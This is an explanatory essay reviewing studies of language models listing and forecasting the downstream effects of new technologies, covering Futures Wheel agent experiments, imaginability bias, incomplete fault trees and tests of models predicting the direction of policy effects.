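No model trained only on old text can yet forecast the effects of the car, so most researchers ask a current model to list the downstream effects of a technology that is still new. The model can't have seen the answers in training, because nobody knows them yet. But researchers can't check the list against real outcomes either, so they count the effects on it or ask people to rate them.

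The usual exercise is the Futures Wheel, which the futurist Jerome Glenn described in 1972. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) report in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* that Futures Platform and 4Strat already sell AI tools for the exercise, and that the European Commission uses 4Strat's. They found no published test of whether the AI improves the results.

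### How the Futures Wheel works

A group writes a trend, idea or event in the middle of a sheet of paper, such as "toys that answer children's questions become common". The members ask, "If this occurs, what happens next?" and write their answers in a ring around it. One answer might be that children take their questions to the toy instead of their parents. The group then asks the same question about each answer and writes the results in a second ring. Perhaps parents learn less about what their children find difficult. An effect in the third ring might be that schools have to spot learning problems that parents used to notice. Groups usually stop at the third ring. If the first ring has five effects, each of them leads to three in the second ring, and each of those leads to two in the third, the page already holds 50 effects.

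In one common version of the futures wheel, a group records an effect only if everyone finds it plausible. This keeps out silly ideas, but also surprising ones. If each of five people independently has a 70% chance of accepting a correct but surprising effect, the group will record it only 17% of the time. Under this rule, the transport analysts who underestimated the shipping container might have left out most of its effects.

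A finished wheel shows which effects might lead to which others, but doesn't give their probabilities, sizes or dates. Of the four tasks people call forecasting, it covers only listing effects and sometimes giving their direction.

### How agents run it

In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) replaced the group with six agents. Each was a copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have long since surpassed. Their instructions differed only in the attitude to AI they assigned: alarmed, skeptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. The agents worked without seeing each other's answers.

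In the first round, each agent listed the first-order effects of an AI product. In the second, it listed the consequences of each effect. In the third, it received every two-step path it had written and listed the "systemic" consequences, meaning those with a significant impact on markets, public health, safety, rights or society at large. The agent then sorted these into risks, benefits and unclear cases, and another model removed duplicate risks.

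The agents were told to express each effect "as a present certainty, not as a future possibility". A third-order effect therefore sounds as certain as a first-order one, even though more has to happen before it occurs.

The choice of attitudes also affected the results. In a pilot where agents had no assigned attitudes, more than 90% of the third-round consequences were risks. When attitudes were assigned, the pessimistic agents listed mostly risks, while the optimistic ones listed more benefits. Such a list is little help in judging whether a technology will do more good than harm, because the balance depends partly on which attitudes the researchers chose.

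Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, gave their agents social roles and let them communicate. They started with a developer, a designer, a decision-maker, an end user and a regulator. Each agent named other people the product would affect, which added roles such as parent and clinical pharmacist. The researchers connected the agents in tight clusters, with a few links between clusters. Each agent read the risks raised by certain neighbors and then added its own. Some versions of the system gave priority to risks from agents who linked otherwise separate groups. Zhou and colleagues don't name the language model behind the agents.

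Both designs try to improve on tools from 2023 and 2024, such as AHA!, Farsight and ExploreGen, that suggest possible harms of an AI system. Fröhling and colleagues say such tools tend to favor immediate harms over systemic ones. The GPT-4 lists that Allaham and Diakopoulos tested in 2024 looked plausible but also had gaps.

### Do models produce longer lists?

Fröhling and colleagues chose four AI products at different stages of development. Companion chatbots were in wide use. A soft toy that answers children's science questions was on sale as a test version. "Griefbots", which imitate dead relatives, were in small trials. The "death app", which would match people seeking to end their lives with providers, was only a concept from an art exhibition.

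The death app was a deliberate challenge to the advice of Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon. In *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025), they recommend using experiments to study the near-term effects of technologies that are almost ready. They argue that a short experiment can't measure something like the collapse of nation states, which would take years or generations. Agents can easily list such effects, but that doesn't solve the measurement problem.

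The agents ran the wheel 30 times for each product. The average number of third-round consequences per run ranged from 86 for the toy to 110 for the griefbot. The toy's consequences included 32 risks, or 27 after removing duplicates, and the griefbot's included 58, or 47 after removing duplicates.

For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople completed the same exercise individually on a screen. The experts included teachers for the toy, psychologists for the griefbot, and doctors and nurses for the death app. For these three products, each group of six working without AI produced 7 to 20 distinct risks. Groups that could ask a model for suggestions produced 13 to 33.

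The agents clearly wrote more, but "distinct" overstates how different their items are. The instructions for removing duplicates covered only items with exactly the same meaning. The published griefbot list has separate entries for mental health systems facing overwhelming demand, facing demand for new therapies, and struggling with people who depend on AI. A health ministry would probably treat these as one problem. The researchers used the same procedure on people's lists, which also contain near-repeats, so neither total is a reliable count of different ideas.

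The length of a list also depends on the model. In a preliminary test, GPT-5 produced about 122 consequences per run and GPT-4.1 mini about 81. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini because it cost roughly 75 times less to run. When they repeated the exercise, the number of distinct risks began to level off after about 20 runs.

### Do the lists help people think further ahead?

Zhou and colleagues tested whether reading a model's list helps people produce a better one of their own. They recruited 40 young people, mostly from non-Western backgrounds and mostly frequent chatbot users, and divided them into 11 teams. Five teams read a report with 20 risks of companion chatbots that AI practitioners had suggested. The other six read a report with 20 risks from the agents. Every team then drew a Futures Wheel. These are the average numbers of risks per team:

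| Starting list | First ring | Second ring | Third ring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners' risks (5 teams) | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 15.6 |
| Agents' risks (6 teams) | 5.2 | 8.7 | 7.2 | 21.1 |

The results support a narrower claim than Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the agents' list helped people think more deeply. Teams with the list wrote about 1.7 second-ring risks for every first-ring risk, compared with one for the other teams. But they wrote only about 0.8 third-ring risks for every second-ring risk, compared again with one for the other teams. The teams with the list had a longer third ring because they had more second-ring risks to build on.

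The advantage could also be due to chance. If one of the six teams had been unusually talkative and listed 15 extra risks, that alone would have raised the group's average by 2.5, nearly half the gap of 5.5. The researchers report no significance test for these counts. Because no team started without a list, the results also don't show whether the agents' list helped or the practitioners' list held the other teams back.

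The teams may also have taken their topics from the reports they read. The agents' report had ten technical risks and the practitioners' had six. Teams that read the agents' report listed an average of 3.5 risks about AI systems failing or reaching their limits, while the other teams listed none. However, the agents' report had fewer systemic risks than the practitioners' (four versus six), so copying can't easily explain why its readers listed more than twice as many socioeconomic and environmental harms (5.6 versus 2.4).

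Govers and colleagues instead gave teams an AI assistant during the exercise. Their main study had 54 participants in ten workshops. Six workshops were about a companion chatbot and used the Futures Wheel, free brainstorming, or Empathy Mapping, in which participants imagine what a particular user sees, thinks and feels. The other four were about an AI system for monitoring and allocating donor kidneys and used only the Futures Wheel and Empathy Mapping. Half the teams could ask a tool based on GPT-4.1, also now an old model, for hints and suggestions.

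Teams with AI listed 96 risks and 68 benefits for the chatbot, while teams without it listed 80 risks and 29 benefits. The difference was much smaller for the kidney system, where teams listed 46 risks and 33 benefits with AI, and 42 and 27 without. Overall, teams with AI listed 50% more effects for the chatbot and 14% more for the kidney system. Teams also proposed remedies for the risks. For the kidney system, they proposed 59 with AI, about twice the 29 proposed without it. Govers and colleagues report an overall gain of 22% for the kidney system, but their counts, including remedies, give about 41%.

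They suggest that AI helps most when a team knows enough to judge its suggestions and build on them. This is plausible, but each combination of product, method and AI use was tested in only one workshop, so the difference could be due to who happened to attend.

### What do the ratings measure?

A longer list could just contain more bad ideas, so Fröhling and colleagues also had experts rate the risks for quality. One group of 170 experts rated 110 of the agents' risks, and another group of 120 rated 89 risks from the human sessions. None of the experts knew whether a risk came from a person or a model. The table shows the average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, first for the agents' risks and then for risks from people working without AI. The last column shows how often the experts judged a risk to be systemic.

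| Product | Likelihood (agents / people) | Severity (agents / people) | Novelty (agents / people) | Systemic (agents / people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI toy | 3.79 / 3.71 | 3.69 / 3.44 | 2.88 / 3.11 | 86% / 68% |
| Griefbot | 3.71 / 3.12 | 3.68 / 3.40 | 2.95 / 2.78 | 78% / 52% |
| Death app | 3.79 / 3.81 | 3.78 / 3.54 | 2.88 / 2.98 | 78% / 63% |

The agents' risks scored higher than the human risks for severity on all three products, but clearly higher for likelihood only on the griefbot. The two sets differed little in novelty. These ratings mostly don't support Fröhling and colleagues' main text, which describes the human risks as likelier, more severe and much less novel than the agents'.

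The higher severity scores may partly reflect how the agents worded their risks. The agents listed "Legal and moral frameworks governing personal identity collapse" as a risk of griefbots, while a layperson wrote, "I would make worse decisions in my life". The first would be worse if it happened. The agents also had instructions to find systemic consequences, and the experts judged the results using nearly the same definition of "systemic", so the agents earned their high scores partly by following instructions.

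The likelihood ratings are harder to believe. On average, experts rated the effects of the toy and of the death app, which doesn't exist, equally likely. They also saw each final risk and its impact without the earlier steps it depended on. An expert asked about strain on public health systems may have rated how likely that strain was from any cause, rather than how likely an app was to cause it. The equal ratings don't show that agents can forecast the effects of a finished product and an idea equally well, because raters may not adjust for how much is unknown.

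Seven specialists who discussed the risks in interviews were more critical. Fröhling and colleagues call them "domain leaders", although four were doctoral students. The seven judged about 75% of the agents' risks to be systemic, compared with 93% for the experts. They also disagreed with each other. For the death app, one accepted 58% of the risks as systemic and another 92%.

The specialists' objections were often about causes. One pointed out that data breaches could happen with any AI system. Another doubted that griefbots could cause "a collapse of social cohesion". The larger expert panel had similar doubts about how specific the agents' risks were. When asked whether a risk was unique to the product, the panel gave the agents' risks for the death app 2.87 out of 5 and people's risks 3.54. Readers learn little about a particular technology from generic risks, even if those risks come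 true.

Zhou and colleagues report that connecting agents in a network made the risks they listed more novel. The most novel networked version scored 3.48 out of 5, compared with 2.98 for agents without the network and 2.32 for a single model. But the scoring method makes these results hard to interpret. The researchers matched the systems' risks to 244 risks that 45 practitioners had suggested in earlier workshops. The comparison included only the 108 human risks (44%) that matched at least one system's output. A system therefore got no credit for a risk that none of the practitioners had thought of, even though a test of novelty should reward such risks.

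The five raters gave one of their highest novelty scores to the risk that people would rely too heavily on a chatbot and neglect real relationships. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had documented this harm, so the score may reflect the raters' limited reading more than any discovery by the system.

In workshops run by Govers and colleagues, experts rated the chatbot risks from teams with AI as more plausible (3.86 versus 3.56 out of 5) and more severe (3.56 versus 3.30), but not significantly more novel. For the kidney system, the risks from teams with AI differed significantly only in being more specific to the product, while the benefits those teams listed were less specific. Fewer than a quarter of all the ideas came directly from the AI, so these ratings mostly reflect how people work with a model rather than the model's own list.

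The findings also differ on whether people or models identify broader consequences. Govers and colleagues observed that the risks people listed were more systemic and longer-term than the AI's, which mostly concerned what the model could or couldn't do. Fröhling and colleagues found the opposite. Different instructions probably explain much of the discrepancy. Fröhling's agents had to produce systemic consequences, while Govers's tool used a list of known language-model risks to help teams role-playing as developers. Models seem to produce whichever kind of effect they are prompted for, so neither study shows that they are naturally better or worse than people at identifying wider consequences.

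### What did the agents miss?

The agents and people named some of the same risks in the lists that Fröhling and colleagues published, though the paper doesn't report how many. For the toy, for example, both named misinformation and poor social skills. But the seven specialists added 19 risks they thought were missing from the agents' lists for the toy, the griefbot and the death app.

Many of these additions came from imagining a particular situation. One specialist asked what would happen if a child told the toy about being abused, and whether the school or police would find out. Others thought that children might grieve when a company discontinued their toy, that griefbots might take over funeral arrangements from families and religious communities, and that the death app might create a grey market in drugs.

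The specialists also mentioned electronic waste from discarded toys. None of the 110 agent risks that experts rated was environmental, and environmental effects were almost absent from the tests with GPT-5 and Llama 3.3. The people in the sessions missed them too. These gaps may reflect a tendency to favor familiar effects.

As a rough measure of overlap, the systems in the study by Zhou and colleagues together matched 44% of the practitioners' 244 risks (a recall of 0.44). However, these risks were also only possible effects, and missing one that never happens is not a forecasting error.

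### Is a longer list useful before anyone knows what will happen?

None of the three studies checked whether the effects on its lists occurred. We therefore don't know the precision of any list, whether third-ring effects come true less often than first-ring ones, or whether the agents' extra risks are valuable. Suppose that five of the 15.6 risks named by an average team with the practitioners' list eventually happen. If an average team with the agents' list names the same five and none of its 5.5 additional risks happen, it has gained nothing, and its precision is 24% instead of 32%. If three of the additional risks do happen, the longer list is much better. Zhou and colleagues would have reported the same result in either case.

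The studies also do not independently confirm each other. Daniele Quercia of Nokia Bell Labs co-wrote all three, all three include companion chatbots, and Zhou and colleagues took the risks identified by practitioners from workshops that Govers and colleagues ran.

Some of the forecasts could be checked fairly soon. Fröhling and colleagues have published the agents' and people's lists, and companion chatbots are already in use. One item on the agents' list is a sharp drop in the availability of professional mental health expertise. Researchers could turn this into a question about whether a particular country will have at least 10% fewer registered psychologists in 2030 than in 2026. They could do the same for a random sample from each list and compare how often the agents and the people were right. If the number of psychologists rose, the forecast would have failed, though a fall wouldn't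 show that chatbots had caused it.

Even without such a test, a broad list is useful when checking an item is cheap and missing it would be expensive, because nobody can prepare for an effect that nobody has thought of. Suppose it costs $2,000 to investigate a risk, and catching a real one early would save $1 million. Each item is then worth investigating if it has more than a 0.2% chance of leading to that saving. Investigating all 47 griefbot risks from an average run would cost $94,000. That would be worthwhile with at least a 10% chance of finding one such risk, even if most of the list were wrong.

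But the items must be specific enough to investigate. A toy manufacturer can easily test how its product responds when a child reports abuse, and can fix the response without knowing how often this will happen. The agents' list for the death app includes "Ethical decay spreads widely through societies", which a developer can't test or fix in the same way. The list also has to include something useful that the team would otherwise have missed.

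Someone must also have time to sort the good items from the bad. In Govers and colleagues' workshops, teams mostly turned to the AI when they were out of ideas or nearly out of time. One participant said the team became "less critical of what the tool said" under time pressure. A long list is least useful then, because people are more likely to accept its errors.

The reply also fails when a decision depends on how likely the effects are. A regulator deciding whether to ban griefbots, or a health ministry dividing a fixed budget among ten possible harms, needs probabilities. An average likelihood rating of 3.7 out of 5 can't be converted into a probability, because nobody has checked how often effects with that rating happen.

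## Do models favour effects that are easy to imagine?

The Futures Wheel agents may have overlooked the environment because models, like people, show imaginability bias. This is the tendency to judge an effect more likely, or a list of effects more complete, because the effects named are easy to imagine.

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) illustrated the bias by asking people how many different committees of a given size a group of ten could form. The median guess was 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. The correct answer is 45 in both cases, because every choice of two people leaves a different eight. People guessed higher for small committees because those are easier to picture. The same bias affects how people judge risk. An expedition seems very dangerous to someone who has just heard a vivid list of possible disasters, and safer than it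 is to someone who can't think of any.

In a 1973 paper, Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge the likelihood of a seemingly unique event by trying to construct a story that leads to it. If a good story comes easily, the event seems likely. They expected these stories to be too simple, with few changes and little interaction between them, which may be why simulations of complex systems often give counter-intuitive results. They offered this as speculation, but if it's right, third-order effects should be especially easy to miss, because they can depend on several changes interacting, as the American suburbs depended on cars, roads and cheap land.

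### What people leave out of a list

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) describes the best-known experiment on incomplete lists. Students saw a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, for a car that won't start. Some saw six branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and mischief. Others saw only three of these. All the students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they saw, and how many to "all other problems".

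Students with the full tree put 39% of failures under the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% under "all other problems". Students who didn't see those three branches should therefore have put about 46.8% under "all other problems". They put 14% there and gave most of the rest to the branches they could see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, also give results for professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience:

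| Group and missing branches | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" with branches missing | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students; battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics; starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", while students with the same tree moved 16%. However, only 29 mechanics took part, so the comparison is based on a small sample.

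In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought starting failures were less common overall. So a short list of a technology's harms might mislead a regulator by making the listed harms look too important and the technology as a whole look too safe.

### Why more detail means a higher probability

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some support, written *s*, which is the strength of the evidence that a person can find for it. If exactly one of A and B must be true, then:

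P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose a councillor wonders whether self-driving taxis will lead the city to cut its bus service. In her mind, "the city will cut buses" has a support of 2 and "it won't" has 3, so she gives a cut a probability of 2/5, or 40%. Her adviser then lists reasons the city might cut buses: passengers leave, fare income no longer covers repairs, or something else. These have supports of 1.5, 1 and 0.5. If she adds them, the support for a cut rises to 3 and its probability to 3/6, or 50%, though she has learned nothing new about the city. If the adviser had instead listed ways the buses might survive, and this had raised the support for "it won't" to 4, the probability of a cut would have fallen to 2/6, or 33%.

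The theory assumes that a detailed description of an event usually has at least as much support as a general one, and that the separate parts have at least as much support in total as the detailed description. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) found this pattern in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, when they described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 doctors at Stanford. Doctors who saw two named diagnoses gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. Other doctors saw the same two diagnoses plus three more, and gave the three additions and "none of the above" a total of 69%. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, got 31% from the first group and 16% from the second.

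The longer list may have reminded doctors of illnesses they had forgotten, but forgetting can't be the whole explanation. In Tel Aviv, 52 doctors each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes for a heart attack patient: dying in hospital, dying within a year, living for one to ten years, or living longer. Doctors know that all four are possible, yet the average estimates added up to 164%.

Evidence that fits every possibility makes this worse. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, asked 115 people at Stanford how likely it was that a student was studying each of four social sciences. All but seven gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The totals were higher when the student had taken a course that suits any social scientist, such as statistics, than when the student had taken French literature. A long briefing that makes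 every effect of a technology sound plausible could inflate forecasts in the same way.

### Do models have the same bias?

Models could favour easily imagined effects in two separate ways. They might list familiar effects first and possibly never reach the unfamiliar ones, or they might give too much probability to whatever is on a list, no matter who wrote it. A model could write a narrow list but still give "everything else" a suitably high probability, or write a broad list and overrate every item on it.

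The gaps in the lists from GPT-4 and the Futures Wheel agents are some evidence that models' lists are narrow. One possible cause is the training text. Slovic and colleagues describe a study of two American newspapers in the 1970s. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the newspapers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents. The public's estimates were similarly skewed, and people thought accidents killed about as many as diseases did. A model trained on millions of such articles might pick up the same imbalance.

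Familiar effects may still happen, though. Tversky and Kahneman considered ease of recall a useful guide to how common something is, because common things are usually easier to remember. To test models for bias, researchers could count how many early documents about a new technology mention each possible effect, and check whether models list the most-mentioned effects first. Some years later, they could check whether those effects had happened more often than the rarely mentioned ones. If they hadn't, the models' preference for them would be a bias.

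The evidence that models overrate listed effects is less direct. In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked several older language models for the probabilities of related events. The answers broke the rules of probability in ways that resembled human errors. Andrews and Sarkar also found that irrelevant details could make models' forecasts much less consistent. Both results make it plausible that a detailed description would raise a model's probabilities too, but neither study measured how much probability a model assigns to effects missing from a list.

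The fault-tree experiment would be easy to repeat with models, but it needs a small change for downstream effects. A car usually fails to start for one main reason, while a technology can cause job losses and pollution at the same time, so the probabilities of its effects can add up to more than 100%. Researchers should ask about shares of a fixed total instead. For example, they could ask how many of every 100 complaints that a city receives about self-driving taxis in 2028 will be about each topic on a list, and how many will be about something else.

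Each run would be a new conversation, with half showing the model six topics and half showing only three of them. Suppose that with six topics, the model assigns 35 complaints to the three topics missing from the shorter list and 10 to "something else". With the shorter list, it should assign 45 to "something else". If it assigns 20, it has moved only 10 of the 35 complaints there. The city's records would later show which answer was closer. Reusing the question about the car that won't start would be a poor test, because the models' training data probably includes the published results.

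### How similar are the ideas?

Lists from different users of a model also tend to resemble each other. In 2025, Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed experiments in which people had brainstormed with or without an early version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT users' ideas were less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons. When asked to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, nine ChatGPT users independently came up with the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung, who ran the original experiments, had found that ChatGPT made people's ideas more creative. Both findings can be true, since each person may get a better idea while the group ends up with fewer different ones.

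Better prompts can make a model's ideas more varied. In a 2024 study, Meincke, Terwiesch and Ethan Mollick told GPT-4 to draft a list of product ideas, then make them bolder and more different from each other. This made its ideas nearly as diverse as those of groups of students. Switching to another model may help less. When Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models 50 times each for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver.

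Producing toys and metaphors is different from forecasting, and similar forecasts would be good if they were right. But users can easily mistake similarity for confirmation. If nine government departments each ask a chatbot about self-driving taxis and all report the same main effect, their reports are closer to one opinion than to nine independent ones.

### What more runs can reveal

Suppose a planner asks a model for 40 effects of self-driving taxis, then asks again in a new conversation, and 32 effects appear on both lists. Capture-recapture, the method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake, gives 40 × 40 / 32 = 50 as the number of effects the model tends to list. The taxis could have other effects. For example, fewer road deaths might mean fewer organ donors. If the model never mentions this, the estimate leaves it out, however many times the planner asks.

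How often a model mentions an effect doesn't measure how likely that effect is. "Taxi drivers will lose their jobs" might appear in 95 of 100 runs and "car parks will close" in five, even if the car park closures are more likely. Running the model 10,000 times would estimate these frequencies more precisely, but it would add no information about drivers or car parks.

Repeated runs are still an easy way to collect a model's rarer ideas. An effect that appears in 1% of runs has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 runs. But additional runs soon yield fewer new ideas, as they did for the Futures Wheel agents. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, generate 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics, and only about 200 per topic were distinct. Even when more runs add nothing new, the list may be far from complete.

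### Which remedies work?

Remedies for narrow lists can make overrating worse, because whatever makes an effect easier to imagine may also make it seem likelier.

The most common remedy is to assign the model different roles. This changed the balance of risks and benefits on the Futures Wheel agents' lists, but the lists still underrepresented environmental effects. Assigning roles probably adds some variety, and connecting the agents in a network may too, but the studies of these methods didn't check whether the extra effects occur.

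Another remedy is to use stories. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 45 people, most of whom had technical backgrounds, in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*. Everyone described the possible benefits and harms of a proposed AI health tool. One group began immediately, a second first read short AI-written stories in which such a tool helped or harmed someone, and a third read the stories and discussed them with AI characters playing experts. The researchers then sorted the harms people described into 17 types.

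Among people who read no stories, 79.1% of the harms fell into three types: worse health or well-being (32.3%), loss of a service or benefit (24.2%) and loss of privacy (22.6%). The paper's abstract gives 79.1% as the figure for privacy and well-being alone, but those two add up to 54.9%. Zhao and colleagues measured the variety of answers by their entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly across the types. Entropy was 2.33 bits without stories, 2.93 with stories, and 3.70 with stories and discussion, equivalent to about five, eight and 13 equally common types of harm. Cultural and political harms came up only in the discussion group.

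These differences are large, but the two people who sorted the harms agreed only moderately (0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Participants may also have repeated harms from the stories or the AI characters. And an even spread isn't necessarily accurate. If most real harms turn out to involve privacy, the group without stories will have made the better forecast.

Tversky and Kahneman also thought that a compelling scenario makes it harder to think of others, and that a film about an accidental nuclear war temporarily makes such a war seem more likely. Several contrasting stories are therefore probably safer than one vivid story, and it may be wise to get the probabilities from someone who hasn't read any of them.

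Forecasters can also work backwards from an outcome. A planner might tell a model that it is 2040 and self-driving taxis have made the city's air dirtier, then ask how this happened. The planner can take outcomes from a fixed checklist that covers the environment, family life, crime and so on, so the choice doesn't depend on what the model would have mentioned first. In a 1989 study, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people wrote longer explanations for an event when told it had definitely happened. Longer explanations are useful for finding possible causes, but they aren't necessarily more accurate, and the planner may start to expect dirtier air after explaining it.

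The remaining remedy is to reserve some probability for effects that nobody has listed. An "other" category alone isn't enough, since the students in the fault-tree experiment had one and assigned it too little probability. Warnings may not help much either. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) found that people couldn't avoid being swayed by memorable or easily imagined causes of death, even when warned.

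Redelmeier and colleagues recommend breaking broad categories into parts, so that people compare possibilities described in similar detail. A regulator who receives 30 detailed harms and a single line about "benefits" will tend to overrate the harms, and listing the benefits in the same detail should reduce this. Longer lists changed the doctors' answers, but the researchers didn't check whether 69% was more accurate than 50%.

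A model's past record would probably be a better basis for the reserve. Suppose its lists for ten earlier technologies had covered, on average, 60% of the complaints that residents later made. For the next technology, a planner could set aside 40% for unlisted complaints, whatever figure the model gives, and leave a similar share of the complaints budget unassigned. The model would have to write each list before the complaints came in, so a city that wants such a record by 2030 needs to start saving the lists now.

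## Can models tell which way a policy will push?

A model can identify the right effect but get its direction wrong, as the 1899 newspaper article did when it predicted that cars would make people content to stay in the city. Each link in a chain of effects is a claim that one thing raises or lowers another, so one such mistake can reverse the conclusion.

Suppose a nursery keeps losing staff and decides to fine parents who collect their children late. The manager expects the fine to reduce lateness, less lateness to mean less overtime, and less overtime to mean fewer resignations. But when the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied a fine like this at Israeli daycare centres in 1998, lateness went up. Parents seemed to treat the fine as a price, and to feel better about paying it than about imposing on the staff. If parents at this nursery react the same way and the manager is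 right about the other two steps, the fine will lead to more resignations, so one wrong step is enough to reverse the forecast.

### Forty policies with known results

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested whether models could give the direction of 40 policy effects that economists and other social scientists had already measured. The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which now have successors. Each model answered every question ten times under each of five prompts, for 8,000 answers in total.

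Fourteen of the cases were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a minimum wage increase had reduced employment. The other 26 were directional, and the models had to choose between "increase", "decrease" and "no significant change". The models got 98.7% of the yes-or-no answers right and 69.3% of the directional ones. The 98.7% means very little, because the correct answer to all 14 yes-or-no questions was "no" and a program that always gave that answer would have scored 100%.

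He classed eight of the directional cases as counter-intuitive, including the daycare fine. On these, GPT-5.2 scored 94.5%, Sonnet 4.5 73.5%, Opus 4.6 64.8% and GPT-4.1 43.2%. Across all models and prompts, only 39% of the answers about the daycare fine were right.

### Is intuition the problem?

He concludes that models have absorbed the relevant research but can't fully override their intuitions when the two conflict. The overall scores don't support this, since models got 69% of answers right on the counter-intuitive directional cases and 68.2% on the obvious ones. Much of the difficulty also came from two cases, the daycare fine and American laws on carrying concealed guns (38%). Researchers still debate how the gun laws affect crime. The other six counter-intuitive cases averaged about 79%, better than the obvious ones.

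The results for separate prompts give the theory more support. The last column here is calculated from the published totals:

| Prompt | Eight counter-intuitive cases | Other 18 directional cases |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 70% | 73% |
| Think step by step | 84% | 97% |
| Fill in a structured analysis | 85% | 98% |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 65% | 48% |
| Some analysts say the policy had no effect | 42% | 31% |

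Once models reasoned step by step, they made few mistakes on ordinary cases and noticeably more on counter-intuitive ones. We would expect this if intuition were interfering with their reasoning, but eight cases are too few to be confident.

The wording of the questions may explain many of the other errors. Each directional question asked what would have happened *without* the policy, so the correct answer for the daycare fine is "decrease", and even a model that recalls the study perfectly has to reverse its result before answering. The same reversal applies to obvious cases such as California's tobacco control programme, where the correct answer is "increase" because the programme reduced smoking. When the correct answer was "increase", 72% of the wrong answers were "decrease". He attributes these to intuition, but a model that did not reverse the result would make the same mistake. This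 would also explain why obvious cases were no easier on average and why working in steps helped so much with them.

The questions are also ambiguous. Lateness stayed about the same at the daycare centres that never introduced a fine. "No significant change" is therefore a reasonable answer if the question is read as asking what would have happened without one, but the test counts it as wrong. Asking each question both with and without the policy would show how much the wording matters.

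It's also unclear whose intuition the test measures. He sorted the cases, then had three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine predict all 40 results. They got 63% to 65% right, and their agreement was only fair (0.32, where 1 is perfect).

The biggest limitation for forecasting is contamination, because He deliberately chose studies prominent enough to be in the models' training data. More-cited studies were no easier for the models, and He takes this as evidence that they weren't just looking up results. But a comparison among 40 well-known studies is weak evidence for that. GPT-5.2's 94.5% shows that it can answer questions about famous findings, which is a different task from predicting the effects of a new policy, such as a new kind of fine at a nursery.

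### Experts and false consensus in the prompt

Telling a model that it is an expert is common advice, but here it lowered accuracy on all directional cases from 72% to 53.3%. Most of the wrong answers (65%) were "no significant change". He suggests that the role of econometrician made the models hedge too much. They may also have read the question more literally.

The prompt with the false consensus reduced accuracy more. In this version, the model read that some analysts thought the policy had made no meaningful difference, and had to say whether it agreed. Directional accuracy fell to 34.2%, about the same as random guessing among three answers. Yes-or-no scores barely fell, but only because "no" was always correct. If an official mentions in a prompt that colleagues doubt a policy will do anything, the model may simply repeat those doubts.

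### When the same policy has different effects

A fine that increased lateness in Israel might reduce it in Sweden, so a forecaster needs to know when an earlier result applies. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test of this, built from 2,595 papers in leading economics and finance journals. AI models extracted 10,490 findings from them, each with a cause, an outcome, a description of the setting and a label for the effect (positive, negative, not significant or mixed).

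When Lee and colleagues gave 19 models a cause, an outcome and a setting, the best reached about 84% accuracy. The researchers then gave the models an example from a related study before asking about a new setting. One pair of studies concerned insurance subsidies. The models learned that a higher subsidy had increased the take-up of insurance in Jiangxi province, China, and had to say what one did in an American insurance exchange. These are the average results for 415 such pairs:

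| | Without the example | With the example |
|---|---|---|
| Both studies had the same label (291 pairs) | 83.3% | 87.7% |
| The studies had different labels (124 pairs) | 55.8% | 44.3% |

A precedent helped the models a little when it applied and hurt them more when it didn't. Across all pairs, the models averaged 74.8% with a precedent, while copying its label would have scored 70.1%. Historical analogies for new technologies carry the same risk, since nobody can check in advance whether they apply.

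Models differed a lot, however. On the 124 pairs with different labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 80.6% of the time, and GPT-4o mini, a much older model, was right 28.2% of the time. In only 50 of those pairs, the two studies found effects in opposite directions. In the rest, at least one study found a mixed result or no significant effect.

Models were especially bad at predicting that a study would find no significant effect. They were right about 77.6% of positive effects, 64.0% of negative ones and only 19.2% of non-significant ones. This may be partly because leading journals prefer to publish clear effects, which biases models towards predicting them. A non-significant result doesn't show that the effect is zero, since the study may have been too small to detect one. But policies often do very little, and a model that nearly always predicts a change will make them look more consequential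 than they are.

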